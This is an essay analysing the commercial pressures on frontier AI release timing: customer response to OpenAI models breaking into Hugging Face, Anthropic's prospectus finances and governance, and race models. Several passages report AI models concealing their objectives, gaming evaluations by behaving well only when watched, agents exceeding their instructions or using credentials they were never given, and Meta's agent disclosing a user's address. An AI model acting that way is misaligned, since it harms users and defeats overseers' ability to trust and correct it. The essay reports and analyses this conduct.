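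### Did businesses leave OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in?

OpenAI disclosed on July 21, 2026 that its unreleased models had caused the break-in at Hugging Face, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026). This is a hard test for the idea that customers restrain AI companies. The failure was serious, the press covered it widely and most business customers could leave with little trouble. Ramp's monthly figures run from the month before the disclosure, in Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026), to October:

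| Month in 2026 | Businesses paying OpenAI | Businesses paying Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| June | 39.5% | 42.4% |
| July | 39.7% | 43.5% |
| August | 39.8% | 43.8% |
| September | 40.6% | 43.8% |
| October | 40.6% | 44.8% |

OpenAI's share did not fall in any month after the disclosure. In August, the first full month, it rose by only 0.09 points, while the share of businesses paying for any AI rose by 0.40. If OpenAI had matched that growth, it would have gained another 0.31 points, or about 260 businesses in a sample of 85,000. The break-in may not explain even that small gap, because Ramp had already recorded a slight fall for OpenAI in June. In September OpenAI gained more than Anthropic. Kharazian reported that OpenAI's share was flat in October while overall adoption rose by a full point. But that stall followed a month of strong growth, so it is hard to attribute to a break-in disclosed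 in July.

The index can show a sudden loss, as it did in April when OpenAI's share fell by 2.9 points. (OpenAI's share that month was 32.3%, so far below its June share that Ramp probably changed its sample or method in between.) But the index counts which firms pay, not how much they spend. A firm that used both companies could have moved most of its work to Anthropic in August and still counted as an OpenAI customer.

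Customers who wanted a supplier with a clean record also had trouble finding one. Anthropic made a similar admission within days, according to ITPro's *After OpenAI-Hugging Face, how do IT leaders need to change* (2026), but stressed that its agents had run without the safeguards it adds before general release. Daniel Card, a security consultant, told ITPro that such tests commonly go wrong. A buyer who accepted these explanations could treat the break-ins as testing accidents and keep using the products.

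### Three figures for OpenAI's revenue

Revenue could reveal a shift in spending that a count of customers misses. The reports about OpenAI give its run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, and they conflict:

- In August, Bloomberg's sources put it at more than $40 billion, as Financial Express' *OpenAI’s annualised revenue crosses $40 billion as AI growth accelerates* (2026) relayed.
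- On September 29, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios that it was nearing $70 billion and that sales to businesses had more than doubled since July.
- On October 8, Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, gave $50 billion. A source gave Reuters almost the same figure for September, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026).

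OpenAI neither boomed nor collapsed after the break-in. The first two reports alone would suggest a boom, and the last two alone might suggest a collapse, because the figures use different accounting.

Anthropic counts as revenue everything customers pay for its models through cloud companies such as Amazon, while OpenAI leaves such sales out. Investors tried to restate OpenAI's revenue on Anthropic's basis and got $40 billion for August, according to a Financial Times report summarized in Asianet Newsable's *MSFT, ORCL, NVDA, QQQ In Focus*. When OpenAI later told them that revenue had grown by 70%, they added 70% to the $40 billion, according to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026). That gives $68 billion, the figure CNBC reported, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (2026). But the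 70% covered growth since the start of July, according to CNA's *OpenAI's annualized recurring revenue nears $70 billion, source says*. Adding it to an August figure probably counted some of the summer's growth twice.

A rougher but fairer comparison uses OpenAI's own accounting throughout. If its run rate was $50 billion at the end of September after growing by 70%, it was about $29 billion at the start of July. Reuters put OpenAI's second-quarter revenue at $6.7 billion, or about $27 billion a year, which is close to that figure. So OpenAI seems to have added around $20 billion of annualized revenue in the same three months that it disclosed the break-in. The 70% comes from an anonymous source, and OpenAI was seeking money from investors at the time, so it had a reason to present its growth well.

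These figures show that OpenAI didn't lose enough customers to stop its growth, but not how fast it would have grown without the break-in. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Revenue Run Rate Nears $50 Billion, Less Than Reported* (2026) attributed the faster sales to newer models and coding tools. OpenAI told investors that growth had accelerated after it launched GPT-6 Astra and that lower prices had increased use of its cheaper models, according to The Paypers (2026). Some customers may have left, while new customers or heavier use may have more than made up for the lost revenue. The totals also combine business and consumer revenue. Consumers brought in more revenue in the third quarter than in all of 2025, a source told Reuters in the report CNA carried.

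If the break-in had cost OpenAI a tenth of a $50 billion run rate for a full year, which the evidence doesn't suggest, the company would have lost $5 billion in revenue. On the same invented figures, a month of testing to avoid such a loss would be worth at most $25 million, a small fraction of what the delay costs. OpenAI did pause some training and hold back a model that autumn, but fear of losing customers on this scale would not have been enough reason to do either.

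### Failures that customers can't see

Some people who work on AI safety think customers make companies more careful, but about the wrong things. Customers notice at once when a service goes down or a program doesn't run. They have a much harder time noticing deception, in which a model conceals what it is doing or why. Evaluation gaming, in which a model behaves well only because it recognizes a test or scores well by exploiting a flaw in how the test is marked, is also much harder to notice. In both cases, the customer may receive work that looks good and see no reason to complain.

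A company that spends $100 million on preventing outages can expect to win contracts, but most buyers would see no difference in the product if it spent that money on detecting deception. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to fund reliability but need other reasons to fund research on hidden failures. Developers also often train models on people's ratings of their answers, which rewards a model for seeming to do what users want. A company may then see complaints fall, conclude that its model is safe and look no further.

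Anthropic's prospectus supports part of this argument. The company told investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment with human intentions "may decline as a result", according to Nolan. It also warned that it might not discover some new capabilities until after releasing a model, according to The New Republic. Even a dramatic failure can go unnoticed at first. OpenAI's employees did not know for several days that their models had broken into Hugging Face, according to Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*.

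The aftermath of that break-in, however, suggests that the argument is incomplete. The failure was highly visible once OpenAI disclosed it, but the victim was another company, and business customers mostly stayed. Outages, high prices and long data retention were less alarming, but they affected the customers themselves. This suggests that customers punish a failure only if they can see it and it affects them directly. A catastrophe may give buyers no warning they could act on, and most of the harm would fall on people who never bought the model.

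Buyers could help expose hidden failures. For example, a large customer could refuse to sign a contract until independent experts had tested the model for deception. But the customer would have to pay for the tests or accept a delay, while everyone else would get most of the benefit, so each buyer has a reason to leave the testing to others.

### When agents work for hours

The strongest reply to the argument is that it fits chatbots better than agents. A person usually reads a chatbot's answer before acting on it, but an agent may work for hours with access to a company's files and accounts, and act without asking anyone. Tech Times reports that AI agents write roughly 11% of live updates to Uber's internal systems without human review. A firm that works this way needs its agents to stay within their instructions.

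Small error rates also add up over long tasks. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of exceeding its instructions at each step, a customer might accept the risk for a single step, but the chance that it happens at least once in 200 steps is about 18%. To bring the risk for the whole task down to 1%, the developer would have to make each step about 20 times safer. Customers would pay for that improvement because they would suffer the damage themselves. Keeping an agent within its instructions is also much of what safety researchers mean by control.

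The New Republic reported that in autumn 2026 Meta's agent Muse, without telling its user, accepted a low offer for something he was selling online and sent the buyer his home address. A company that sells agents to businesses could lose customers if failures like this were common.

The overlap is limited because customers also want agents that don't give up. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after it did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Annualized Revenue Nears $70 Billion Amid Enterprise Growth* (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, on the tradeoff between keeping a model within scope and "avoiding laziness" when a task "hits friction". Customers will complain if an agent stops at every obstacle, but if it gets past one by using a password it was never meant to have, they may see only that the job is done.

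The arithmetic above also assumes that an agent makes mistakes at random, so tests can measure how often it fails. But a model that behaves well whenever it might be caught would also pass those tests. Longer tasks could make such a model harder to catch, because a firm that hands over eight hours of work to save staff time is unlikely to spend eight hours checking it.

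## Do investors, revenue needs and spending commitments slow releases or speed them up?

Customers provide only part of the money behind a frontier model, and investors provide much of the rest. Investors who fear a disaster could refuse to invest, which would slow releases. Developers also sign multi-year contracts with suppliers of chips and data centers, and a developer that owes them large sums needs something to sell, which pushes it to release sooner.

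The fullest public record of a frontier developer's finances is the prospectus that Anthropic filed on October 26, 2026, before its initial public offering. Anthropic faces legal risk if it misstates the figures, so they deserve more trust than the anonymous briefings behind most reports about OpenAI. Anthropic amended the prospectus on November 2 and November 10, and its shares began trading on November 19.

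### Revenue, losses and cash

Anthropic's revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. Third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, up from $11.56 billion in the second quarter, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*.

The company also reported a net loss of about $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, but around $94 billion of that was a non-cash loss on convertible notes and similar instruments. These are loans that later turn into shares, and Anthropic had raised billions from Amazon, Google and others this way. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) explains that the notes became more valuable as the company did, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss.

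Anthropic's business roughly breaks even. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. It would have made a profit in the third quarter without a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations to charity.

Anthropic also had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. thezvi notes that the company had raised $141.1 billion in total by June, so it had spent little of its investors' money. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that the company expected to raise another $84.6 billion, after fees, from the listing and a private sale of shares to business partners. That would bring its cash and short-term investments to about $217 billion.

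### Why the totals run from $417 billion to $900 billion

Much of that money will go to suppliers under take-or-pay contracts, which require the company to pay for computing capacity even if it doesn't use it. Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud services by April 2036. If it spends less, it must pay the difference, and it can cancel only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract, according to Mint's *Explained*.

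Developers sign such contracts because they can't buy enough computing capacity at short notice. Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, before it knows how much its customers will want. It told investors that the supply of advanced AI would be "limited principally by the availability of compute", according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*.

In that report, Reuters used a draft of the prospectus and counted $518 billion in commitments to six suppliers, about 80% of it payable regardless of use. That 80% comes from about $414 billion in contracts with Google ($111.1 billion), Amazon ($110 billion), Microsoft ($31.4 billion) and Broadcom, which leases equipment to Anthropic ($161.2 billion). Anthropic can hardly get out of any of these contracts. The rest was up to $84.5 billion with Elon Musk's xAI, most of which Anthropic could cancel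 with 90 days' notice, and an expected $20 billion or more with the chipmaker AMD.

Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* puts the fixed part at $417 billion, nearly the same as the total for those four contracts. UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* cites a Fortune count that also includes capacity Anthropic has reserved for later years. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* notes that Anthropic blacked out its own total in the first public version of the prospectus. Journalists therefore had to add up the contracts themselves, and they made different choices about what to include.

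| Total | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $417 billion | Contracts since late 2025 that Anthropic has to pay whatever happens to its business | Yeni Şafak |
| About $450 billion | Cloud computing agreements over seven to ten years, most of them noncancelable | The Wall Street Journal, quoted by thezvi |
| $518 billion | Six suppliers in the draft prospectus, about 80% of it fixed | CNA |
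| $542–567 billion | The $417 billion plus capacity reserved for 2028–2031 | UA.News |
| Up to $807 billion | All the contracts in the first public filing, including some that Anthropic can cancel | Muppidi and Hirsch |
| $900.9 billion | Anthropic's own total on November 10 for purchases and leases, nearly all for computing | Observer |

Even the largest total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to spend under deals that don't fix a dollar amount, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*.

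The payment dates matter more than the total for a decision about next month's release. Of the $900.9 billion, $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027 and about half is due by the end of 2030. The remaining payments run as late as 2045.

### How quickly a model loses its value

Anthropic's costs are mostly fixed years ahead, but most of its customers pay by usage and many can leave at any time. To retain them, the company has to keep offering something new. Yeni Şafak reports that more than 80% of its revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old.

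That percentage overstates how fast customers lose interest in a model. A company that launches a better model every couple of months will make most of its sales from new models, even if every customer would have stayed with the old one if no better model had come out. The percentage does show that buyers move quickly to better models.

Falling prices are a clearer reason to hurry. The price of processing a given amount of text with AI fell from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in October 2026, or roughly 15% a month, according to Morningstar data cited by Yeni Şafak. OpenAI cut one of its prices by 80% in July, and Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20% in September. If prices kept falling by 15% a month, a developer that released a model a month late could charge about 15% less for the same work.

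Lower prices don't have to reduce revenue, since customers may use much more. Malik Ahmed Khan, a Morningstar analyst, said even a 90% price cut would not shrink total spending on AI if usage kept growing as it had. Margins may hold up too. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic said it lowered the cost of typical tasks on two new models in September "while preserving our margins", partly by making the models more efficient.

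Economists and analysts disagree about how long developers can earn high profits from their models. Narayanan and Kapur, in *Up the Stack*, expect competition to push the price of using a model toward the cost of running it, because rival models are similar and customers can switch easily. They think developers will have to earn their profits from products built on top of the models. Morningstar's *Moats and Monetization in AI* is more optimistic and argues that the leading developers are building lasting advantages, including cheaper computing and data from their many users. If Narayanan and Kapur are right, a model earns most of its profit in the short time before others match it, so delaying its release could lose the developer much of that profit.

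Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, made that argument in June 2026 (quoted in Willison 2026). Training a frontier model is enormously expensive, and the developer recovers much of the cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink. "Every week of delay," he wrote, "is eating into the narrow window" for recovering that cost. Ball was criticizing government limits on who could use new models, but the argument applies equally to delays a company chooses.

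How much revenue a developer loses by delaying a release depends on what ends its lead over rivals. Suppose a model would earn an extra $1 billion a month for six months, until a rival matched it. If the rival's launch date is already fixed, releasing a month late leaves only five months of extra income, and the developer loses $1 billion for good. If the rival can catch up only by studying the released model, its launch also slips by a month, so the developer still gets six months of extra income, starting a month later.

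ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. On that estimate, this learning cuts the American lead by about half, and some of it can start only when a model goes on sale. But if Anthropic delays a model, OpenAI and Google won't hold back theirs. Ball's argument is therefore stronger for close American rivals than for competitors who copy.

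### What one month costs Anthropic

The filing lets us replace the invented $400 million in the decision rule with a rough estimate of m, the profit a company gives up by waiting a month. Anthropic doesn't publish this figure, so the estimate needs two assumptions.

One concerns lost sales. The company's revenue was $5.4 billion higher in the third quarter than in the second, or $1.8 billion a month. Some of that increase came from newly released models and the rest from more people using existing models.

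The other concerns costs that the company avoids when it loses a sale. Tom's Hardware estimates that in the first half of 2026 the company spent 15 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing to serve customers and 19 cents on partners' fees and marketing, leaving 66 cents. A developer that rents computing by the hour would save the 15 cents when it lost a sale. Under a take-or-pay contract it would still have to pay them, so if the capacity sits idle and the company saves all of the fees and marketing, each lost dollar of revenue costs it 81 cents.

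| What one month without the new model does | Lost revenue | Lost profit if capacity sits idle |
|---|---|---|
| Removes 25% of the quarter's growth | $0.45 billion | $0.4 billion |
| Removes all of the quarter's growth | $1.8 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Removes all sales of models under six months old | $4.5 billion | $3.7 billion |

The last row is an upper limit, because a company that delays one model still sells its others. The middle row is probably also too high for a single model, but it is reasonable for a launch that the company's growth depends on. None of the rows includes s, the value of customers who leave permanently.

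At $1.5 billion, with the same 0.5-point fall in the chance of an incident, a month of testing pays for itself only if an incident would cost the company more than about $290 billion, which is over a fifth of Anthropic's stock market value soon after the listing. At $0.4 billion, the threshold drops to about $70 billion. So the company has most reason to rush its most important launches, which are also likely to involve the most capable models.

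Without fixed contracts, the middle estimate in the table would be $1.2 billion. Paying for capacity in advance adds only about $0.3 billion to the push, far less than one might expect from a $900 billion commitment.

### Money the company owes anyway

Most of the cost is the same whenever a company releases a model, so it shouldn't affect the timing. Anthropic owes its suppliers $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027 whether it releases a model in January or February. Executives may still feel that expensive data centers ought to be earning something, and that feeling could hurry them, but rushing a release for that reason would be a mistake by the company's own standards.

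Fixed payments do change a rational company's decision when it might be unable to make them, because a company close to default would give up a lot of safety for a month's revenue. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic warned investors that slower growth could leave it short of cash and raise the risk of default, since its revenue depends on usage and many of its costs don't.

Anthropic was far from that point in late 2026. It had $217 billion, enough to pay the next year's commitments three times over, and a delay that cost $1.5 billion would have used less than 1% of that. A developer in that position can afford to wait six months, so the next year's commitments don't force it to release early.

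Anthropic will find it harder to meet the payments due between October 2027 and the end of 2030, which come to roughly $380 billion, or about $117 billion a year. Its third-quarter revenue, scaled up to a full year, was $68 billion, and it also has to cover staff and other costs. It has to keep growing quickly, and it expects much of that growth to come from new models. Lenders see some risk in this. The company's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, according to thezvi.

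So the spending commitments barely affect whether a given model comes out in January or February. But they make it much harder for the company to stop releasing better models for a year or two, because it signed the contracts expecting to have those models to sell. Choosing a slower pace would have cost the company less before it signed.

### When there aren't enough chips

The estimate of $1.5 billion assumes that capacity sits idle when a new model is late, which was rarely true in 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic told investors it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute". In the third quarter, it was so short of compute that it bought $5 billion of short-term capacity. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* reports that this capacity cost far more than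 the long-term contracts and was a main cause of the quarter's operating loss.

A company loses less by delaying a new model if customers are already waiting for its existing ones. It can serve them with the chips the new model would have used, and it may avoid buying more capacity at high prices. It also doesn't pay for unused capacity under take-or-pay contracts, because it has none.

A chip shortage can delay a large, slow model, but it gives a company a reason to release a more efficient one sooner. If a new model does the same work with 20% less computing, the company can serve 25% more work from the same chips. Observer describes the two models that Anthropic released on November 9, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, as promising lower costs and faster speeds.

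The freed chips may also go to research. Serving customers accounted for less than a third of Anthropic's computing costs in the first half of the year, and most of the rest went on training, research and the company's own use of Claude. A developer that delays a release and gives the spare chips to its researchers develops its next model sooner, even though the public sees a pause.

Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* suggests that developers may stop selling their best models. A company with a narrow lead could use its newest model to build software that competitors can't match with older ones, and sell the software instead. It would lose much of its revenue from customers who pay to use the model directly, which would hurt before a stock market listing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has rejected the idea. A company that did this would be withholding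 the model for purely commercial reasons, and the model would be no safer for the staff and systems that used it inside the company.

### What investors paid for

Anthropic gave investors plenty of warning before its share sale. It listed 88 risk factors over 93 pages, according to Mint, beginning with the admission that its models had behaved in "unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways". It also mentioned catastrophic or existential risks to humanity. The company had planned to sell its shares at $70 to $78 but sold them at $83, and they opened at $111.50, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026). The offering raised $81.3 billion, more than any previous offering.

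Some investors valued Anthropic at about $2 trillion in mid-October and at $1.5 trillion a week later, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026). It is unclear whether safety was a reason for the fall, which followed an event where Anthropic showed investors some of its finances. Growth had slowed from 145% in the second quarter to 45% in the third, technology shares were falling worldwide and borrowing had become more expensive.

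The safety warnings had come out earlier. At the end of September, a Reuters article, published in The Business Times as *Safer AI through more powerful models?*, described the draft prospectus, including its passages on human extinction. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for a slowdown in AI development that same month. Neither seems to have moved the $2 trillion estimate, which fell only when the growth figures arrived. Private estimates are rough, and general nervousness about AI may include some fear of accidents, but the timing suggests the estimate fell because of growth and the markets.

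An investor who takes the danger of an accident seriously can still spend nearly all their time on revenue forecasts, partly because a small chance of disaster has a small effect on the share price. If investors thought there was a 2% chance of an accident that would make the shares worthless, that should lower the price by about 2%, or $26 billion for a company worth $1.3 trillion. The doubts about growth and the market lowered the company's value by around $500 billion.

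The risk of the very worst outcomes may not move a company's share price at all. thezvi points out that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone. Nobody could profit from having sold in time, so the possibility gives investors no reason to prefer one to the other. Investors have most to fear from an accident that would ruin the company but leave the stock market intact.

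Investors don't seem to punish short delays either. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had put off training a new base model "for more than a month" to protect it better against theft, and investors still paid more than the company had planned to ask. On the morning the later six-week training delay made headlines, the shares rose by about 7%, according to Tech Trenches. The rise suggests that investors weren't alarmed, but it doesn't show that they liked the delay, because funds that copy the MSCI stock indexes had to buy Anthropic's shares that same day.

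### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic

Anthropic's shareholders would have trouble ordering faster releases, because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. According to Observer, that purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Being a public benefit corporation protects directors who give up some profit for safety. It does much less to make them do so, because under the law of Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, only shareholders can sue to enforce the directors' duty, and they lose money when a release is late.

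Voting rights give firmer protection. thezvi describes five classes of share:

- The public buys Class A shares, which carry ordinary votes.
- Google and Amazon receive Class N shares, which carry none.
- The seven founders together hold a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, however many new shares the company issues.
- The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's mission, holds Class T shares. They pay nothing, but they let the Trust elect a majority of the board.
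- Employees get Class E shares, which count only in certain special votes, mostly in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity.

Mint reports that four founders are enough to decide an ordinary vote, and that a founder can sell or give away up to 98% of the stock they held at the listing before losing their say. Outside shareholders can't outvote the founders even if they all vote together.

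The Trust can't simply overrule the founders, though. Directors it appointed form a majority of the board, and in most companies the board can replace the chief executive. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, dates that majority to April 2026, when the Trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, but his answer to whether the Trust really elects most of the board is "Kinda." Thezvi reads the filing as allowing founders and employees to overrule the Trust if they act together. He expects the Trust to take charge only once enough founders have left, and he thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

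Anthropic's investors once had more power. In June, Fortune (2026) described a "kill switch" that let a supermajority of them end one of the company's safeguards. After the listing, outside shareholders can't form even a simple majority without the founders' votes.

This arrangement protects the founders' judgment about when to release a model. Shareholders can't stop them from delaying one, and stopping them from releasing one that the Trust considers dangerous would require employees, who also own stock, to side with the Trust. The founders have money at stake too. Each planned to sell about $250 million of shares at the listing, although they have made non-binding pledges to give away 80% of their holdings eventually.

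Outside funders also have influence beyond their votes. Amazon has no vote or board seat, but it supplies chips and data centers and has agreed to lend up to $15 billion in stages as Anthropic reaches certain levels of computing capacity. Anthropic will need more capital before 2030, and investors who dislike its pace can decline to provide it. Under the voting rules, the founders can ignore a complaint about one late model, but they can't ignore a general loss of confidence in the company's growth.

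### OpenAI, with thinner margins

OpenAI has also filed confidentially to go public, but Altman called doing so in 2026 "ill-advised". The company plans to wait until 2027 and see how the market receives Anthropic, according to Yeni Şafak. Until OpenAI publishes a prospectus, outsiders have to rely on leaks for its finances. Based on leaked accounts, backofmind's *tokenalysis and john henry* reports that developers such as OpenAI keep about 40% to 60% of their revenue after paying for the computing that serves customers. Anthropic kept about 85% in the first half of 2026, but the periods may differ, so the gap is uncertain. Raffel's *When will language models be good enough?* uses leaked documents to put OpenAI's training costs at roughly $10 billion.

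With margins like those, take-or-pay contracts for computing give a developer a much stronger reason to avoid delay. Suppose a developer keeps 50 cents of each dollar of sales after serving costs, ignoring its other expenses. If it rents computing as needed, losing a dollar of sales costs it 50 cents. If it has already paid for the capacity and can't use it for anything else, the same loss costs it the full dollar. Take-or-pay contracts would therefore double the cost of a delay, while at Anthropic they raise it by about a quarter.

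It is unclear how much of OpenAI's spending is fixed in this way. Its best-known plan, Stargate, is a $500 billion AI infrastructure program, comparable in size to the $518 billion in Anthropic's draft. But CNA reports that OpenAI expects to share the cost with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX. The total is therefore a poor guide to what OpenAI itself would owe in a month when sales were poor.

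Postponing the listing could ease the pressure on OpenAI or prolong it. OpenAI avoids publishing quarterly results for another year, so a late model would attract less attention from shareholders. But it has to keep raising private money, and private investors want to see growth before a company lists.

The listing could also weaken OpenAI's safeguards. Like Anthropic, OpenAI pairs a public benefit corporation with a controlling body that is supposed to protect its mission. OpenAI settled the terms of this structure with state attorneys general in October 2025. A critic of the structure told Fortune he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to change the agreement if the structure kept investors from paying a reasonable price. Investors would then have loosened the rules on who decides about releases, even if they had never asked for a particular model to come out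 sooner.

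## Does competition between companies push releases forward?

A company with no rivals would still want revenue, but it wouldn't permanently lose customers by releasing a month late. Competition adds that loss, which is s in the decision rule. In the invented example, a month's delay cost $600 million, including $200 million from customers who left for competitors. If every developer waited the same month, the delay would cost each only $400 million. A company would then wait if an incident would cost it more than $80 billion, compared with $120 billion if it waited alone.

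A company with $100 billion at stake would wait to release its model if its rivals also waited, but it goes ahead because it expects them not to. When every company reasons this way, the result is a race to the bottom, in which each firm takes less care because its rivals might, and all end up worse off. Researchers have built several mathematical models of such races, and in some of them competition makes companies wait.

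### A race with a single prize

In the best-known of these models, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses how much care to take, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, calculated as skill minus care, wins. If the winner's level of care is 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

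A team receives a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 after a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI works, the team receives 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and at e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins. Each team's skill varies at random between 0 and µ. When µ is large, skill decides most races and a team gains little by being less careful, but when µ is small, a careless team can easily overtake a more skillful one.

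Suppose that none of the n teams knows how skillful anyone is, itself included. They all choose the same level of care, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team cuts its care by a small amount x, two things happen:

- Its chance of winning rises by x/µ. Each extra win is worth care × e, the difference between its own success and a rival's.
- Its AI becomes more dangerous in the races it would have won anyway, which costs it x/n.

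Teams cut care until cutting more would lose them as much as it gains, which happens when care = µ/(e × n). If that exceeds 1, they take complete care. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice. When there are more teams, each takes less care, because it is less likely to win and so has less to lose from making its own AI dangerous.

Information about skill changes the result. A team that knows only its own skill takes risks when that skill is low. If everyone's skill is public, the leader can take only as much care as its lead allows. Any more would make it worthwhile for the runner-up to cut its own care and overtake, so in a close race the leader takes hardly any. The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

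| What each team knows | Two teams, µ = 2, e = 1 | Five teams, µ = 2, e = 1 | Two teams, µ = 5, e = 0.5 | Five teams, µ = 5, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own skill | 33% | 67% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Adding teams usually raises the risk of disaster, but it lowers the risk from 3% to 1% when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own. In that case only unskilled teams take chances, and an unskilled team is unlikely to beat four others. Public information is also sometimes safer than private information. With µ = 0.4 and e = 0.5, two teams cause a disaster 82% of the time if each knows only its own skill and 73% of the time if they know each other's. The risk is lower still, at 60%, if neither team knows even its own skill.

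AI companies publish test scores when they launch a model, so the bottom row probably fits them best. But they compete repeatedly rather than for a single prize, so a company that comes second one month can come first the next. A rival's successful launch also hurts a company far less than a catastrophe would, so e is probably well below 1. Both differences make the real race less dangerous than the most alarming figures in the table imply.

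### When a disaster hits everyone

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the only drawback of taking care is that a team may lose the race. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, instead model firms that must divide scarce resources between speed and safety. The firms are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or surpass people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to lead to disaster when it does.

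They also find that above a critical number of companies, each keeps racing even though it expects AGI to do it more harm than good. In an invented example, four equal companies are racing. The winner gains $60 billion if all goes well, but there is a 40% chance of a disaster that costs every company $100 billion, whoever causes it. A 60% chance of $60 billion is worth $36 billion and the expected loss is $40 billion, so even the winner expects to lose $4 billion, and all four would be better off if they all stopped.

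But a company that drops out alone still faces the $40 billion expected loss, because the other three carry on. Staying in gives it a one-in-four chance of the prize, which is worth $9 billion. UChicago Harris (2026), the university's account of the research, suggests this helps explain why some AI leaders warn about the technology while spending billions on it. It may also explain why they ask for regulation. Bueno de Mesquita says such calls "need not be interpreted solely as acts of public-minded restraint", since common rules ease the pressure on each firm to keep up.

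The same research suggests that one company can sometimes slow its competitors by convincingly committing to move more cautiously. This makes the race safer and can leave every company better off. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by contrast, the size of a shared catastrophe has no effect on when companies deploy. That paper also cites work by Growiec and Prettner in which a higher risk of extinction makes people more impatient, so they invest less in reducing that risk.

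Giving each competing firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few firms, the extra resources can also make AGI safer, because developers can then work on both speed and safety.

These results concern how fast companies develop AI. They don't show when a company would release a model, because it could build one quickly and then keep it off the market.

### Going first or letting a rival go first

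*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies when firms release AI systems. In its model, two firms each have a finished system that may be unsafe. Each can release it now, or test it for one period and then decide whether to release it. If a released system turns out to be unsafe, its maker pays for part of the damage and withdraws it.

Their formulas are easier to follow with invented figures. Suppose a safe system earns $10 billion a period for a firm that has the market to itself, and an unsafe one costs it $90 billion. If there is an 11% chance that the system is unsafe, releasing it now loses the firm $1 billion on average. If one period of testing would detect any flaw, the two firms would both wait if they decided together.

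If they decide separately, each has to consider the advantage of being first. A firm that releases a safe system early keeps more than half of the market when the other arrives. How much more it keeps determines what happens, assuming an 84% chance that both systems are safe:

| Share the first firm keeps | Value of going first | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | $1.26 billion | Both release now |
| 60% | $0.84 billion | Both release now if each expects the other to; otherwise both wait |
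| 55% | $0.42 billion | Both wait |

At 65%, the advantage exceeds the expected loss of $1 billion, so each company releases regardless of what the other does. This is a race to the bottom, since both would make more money if both waited. At 60%, the advantage is too small to justify releasing alone. But if both release, they share the market and each bears half of the expected loss, or $500 million, so the advantage is large enough to justify releasing. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by "fear of missing out". Here, each company might wait if it could be sure that its rival would too.

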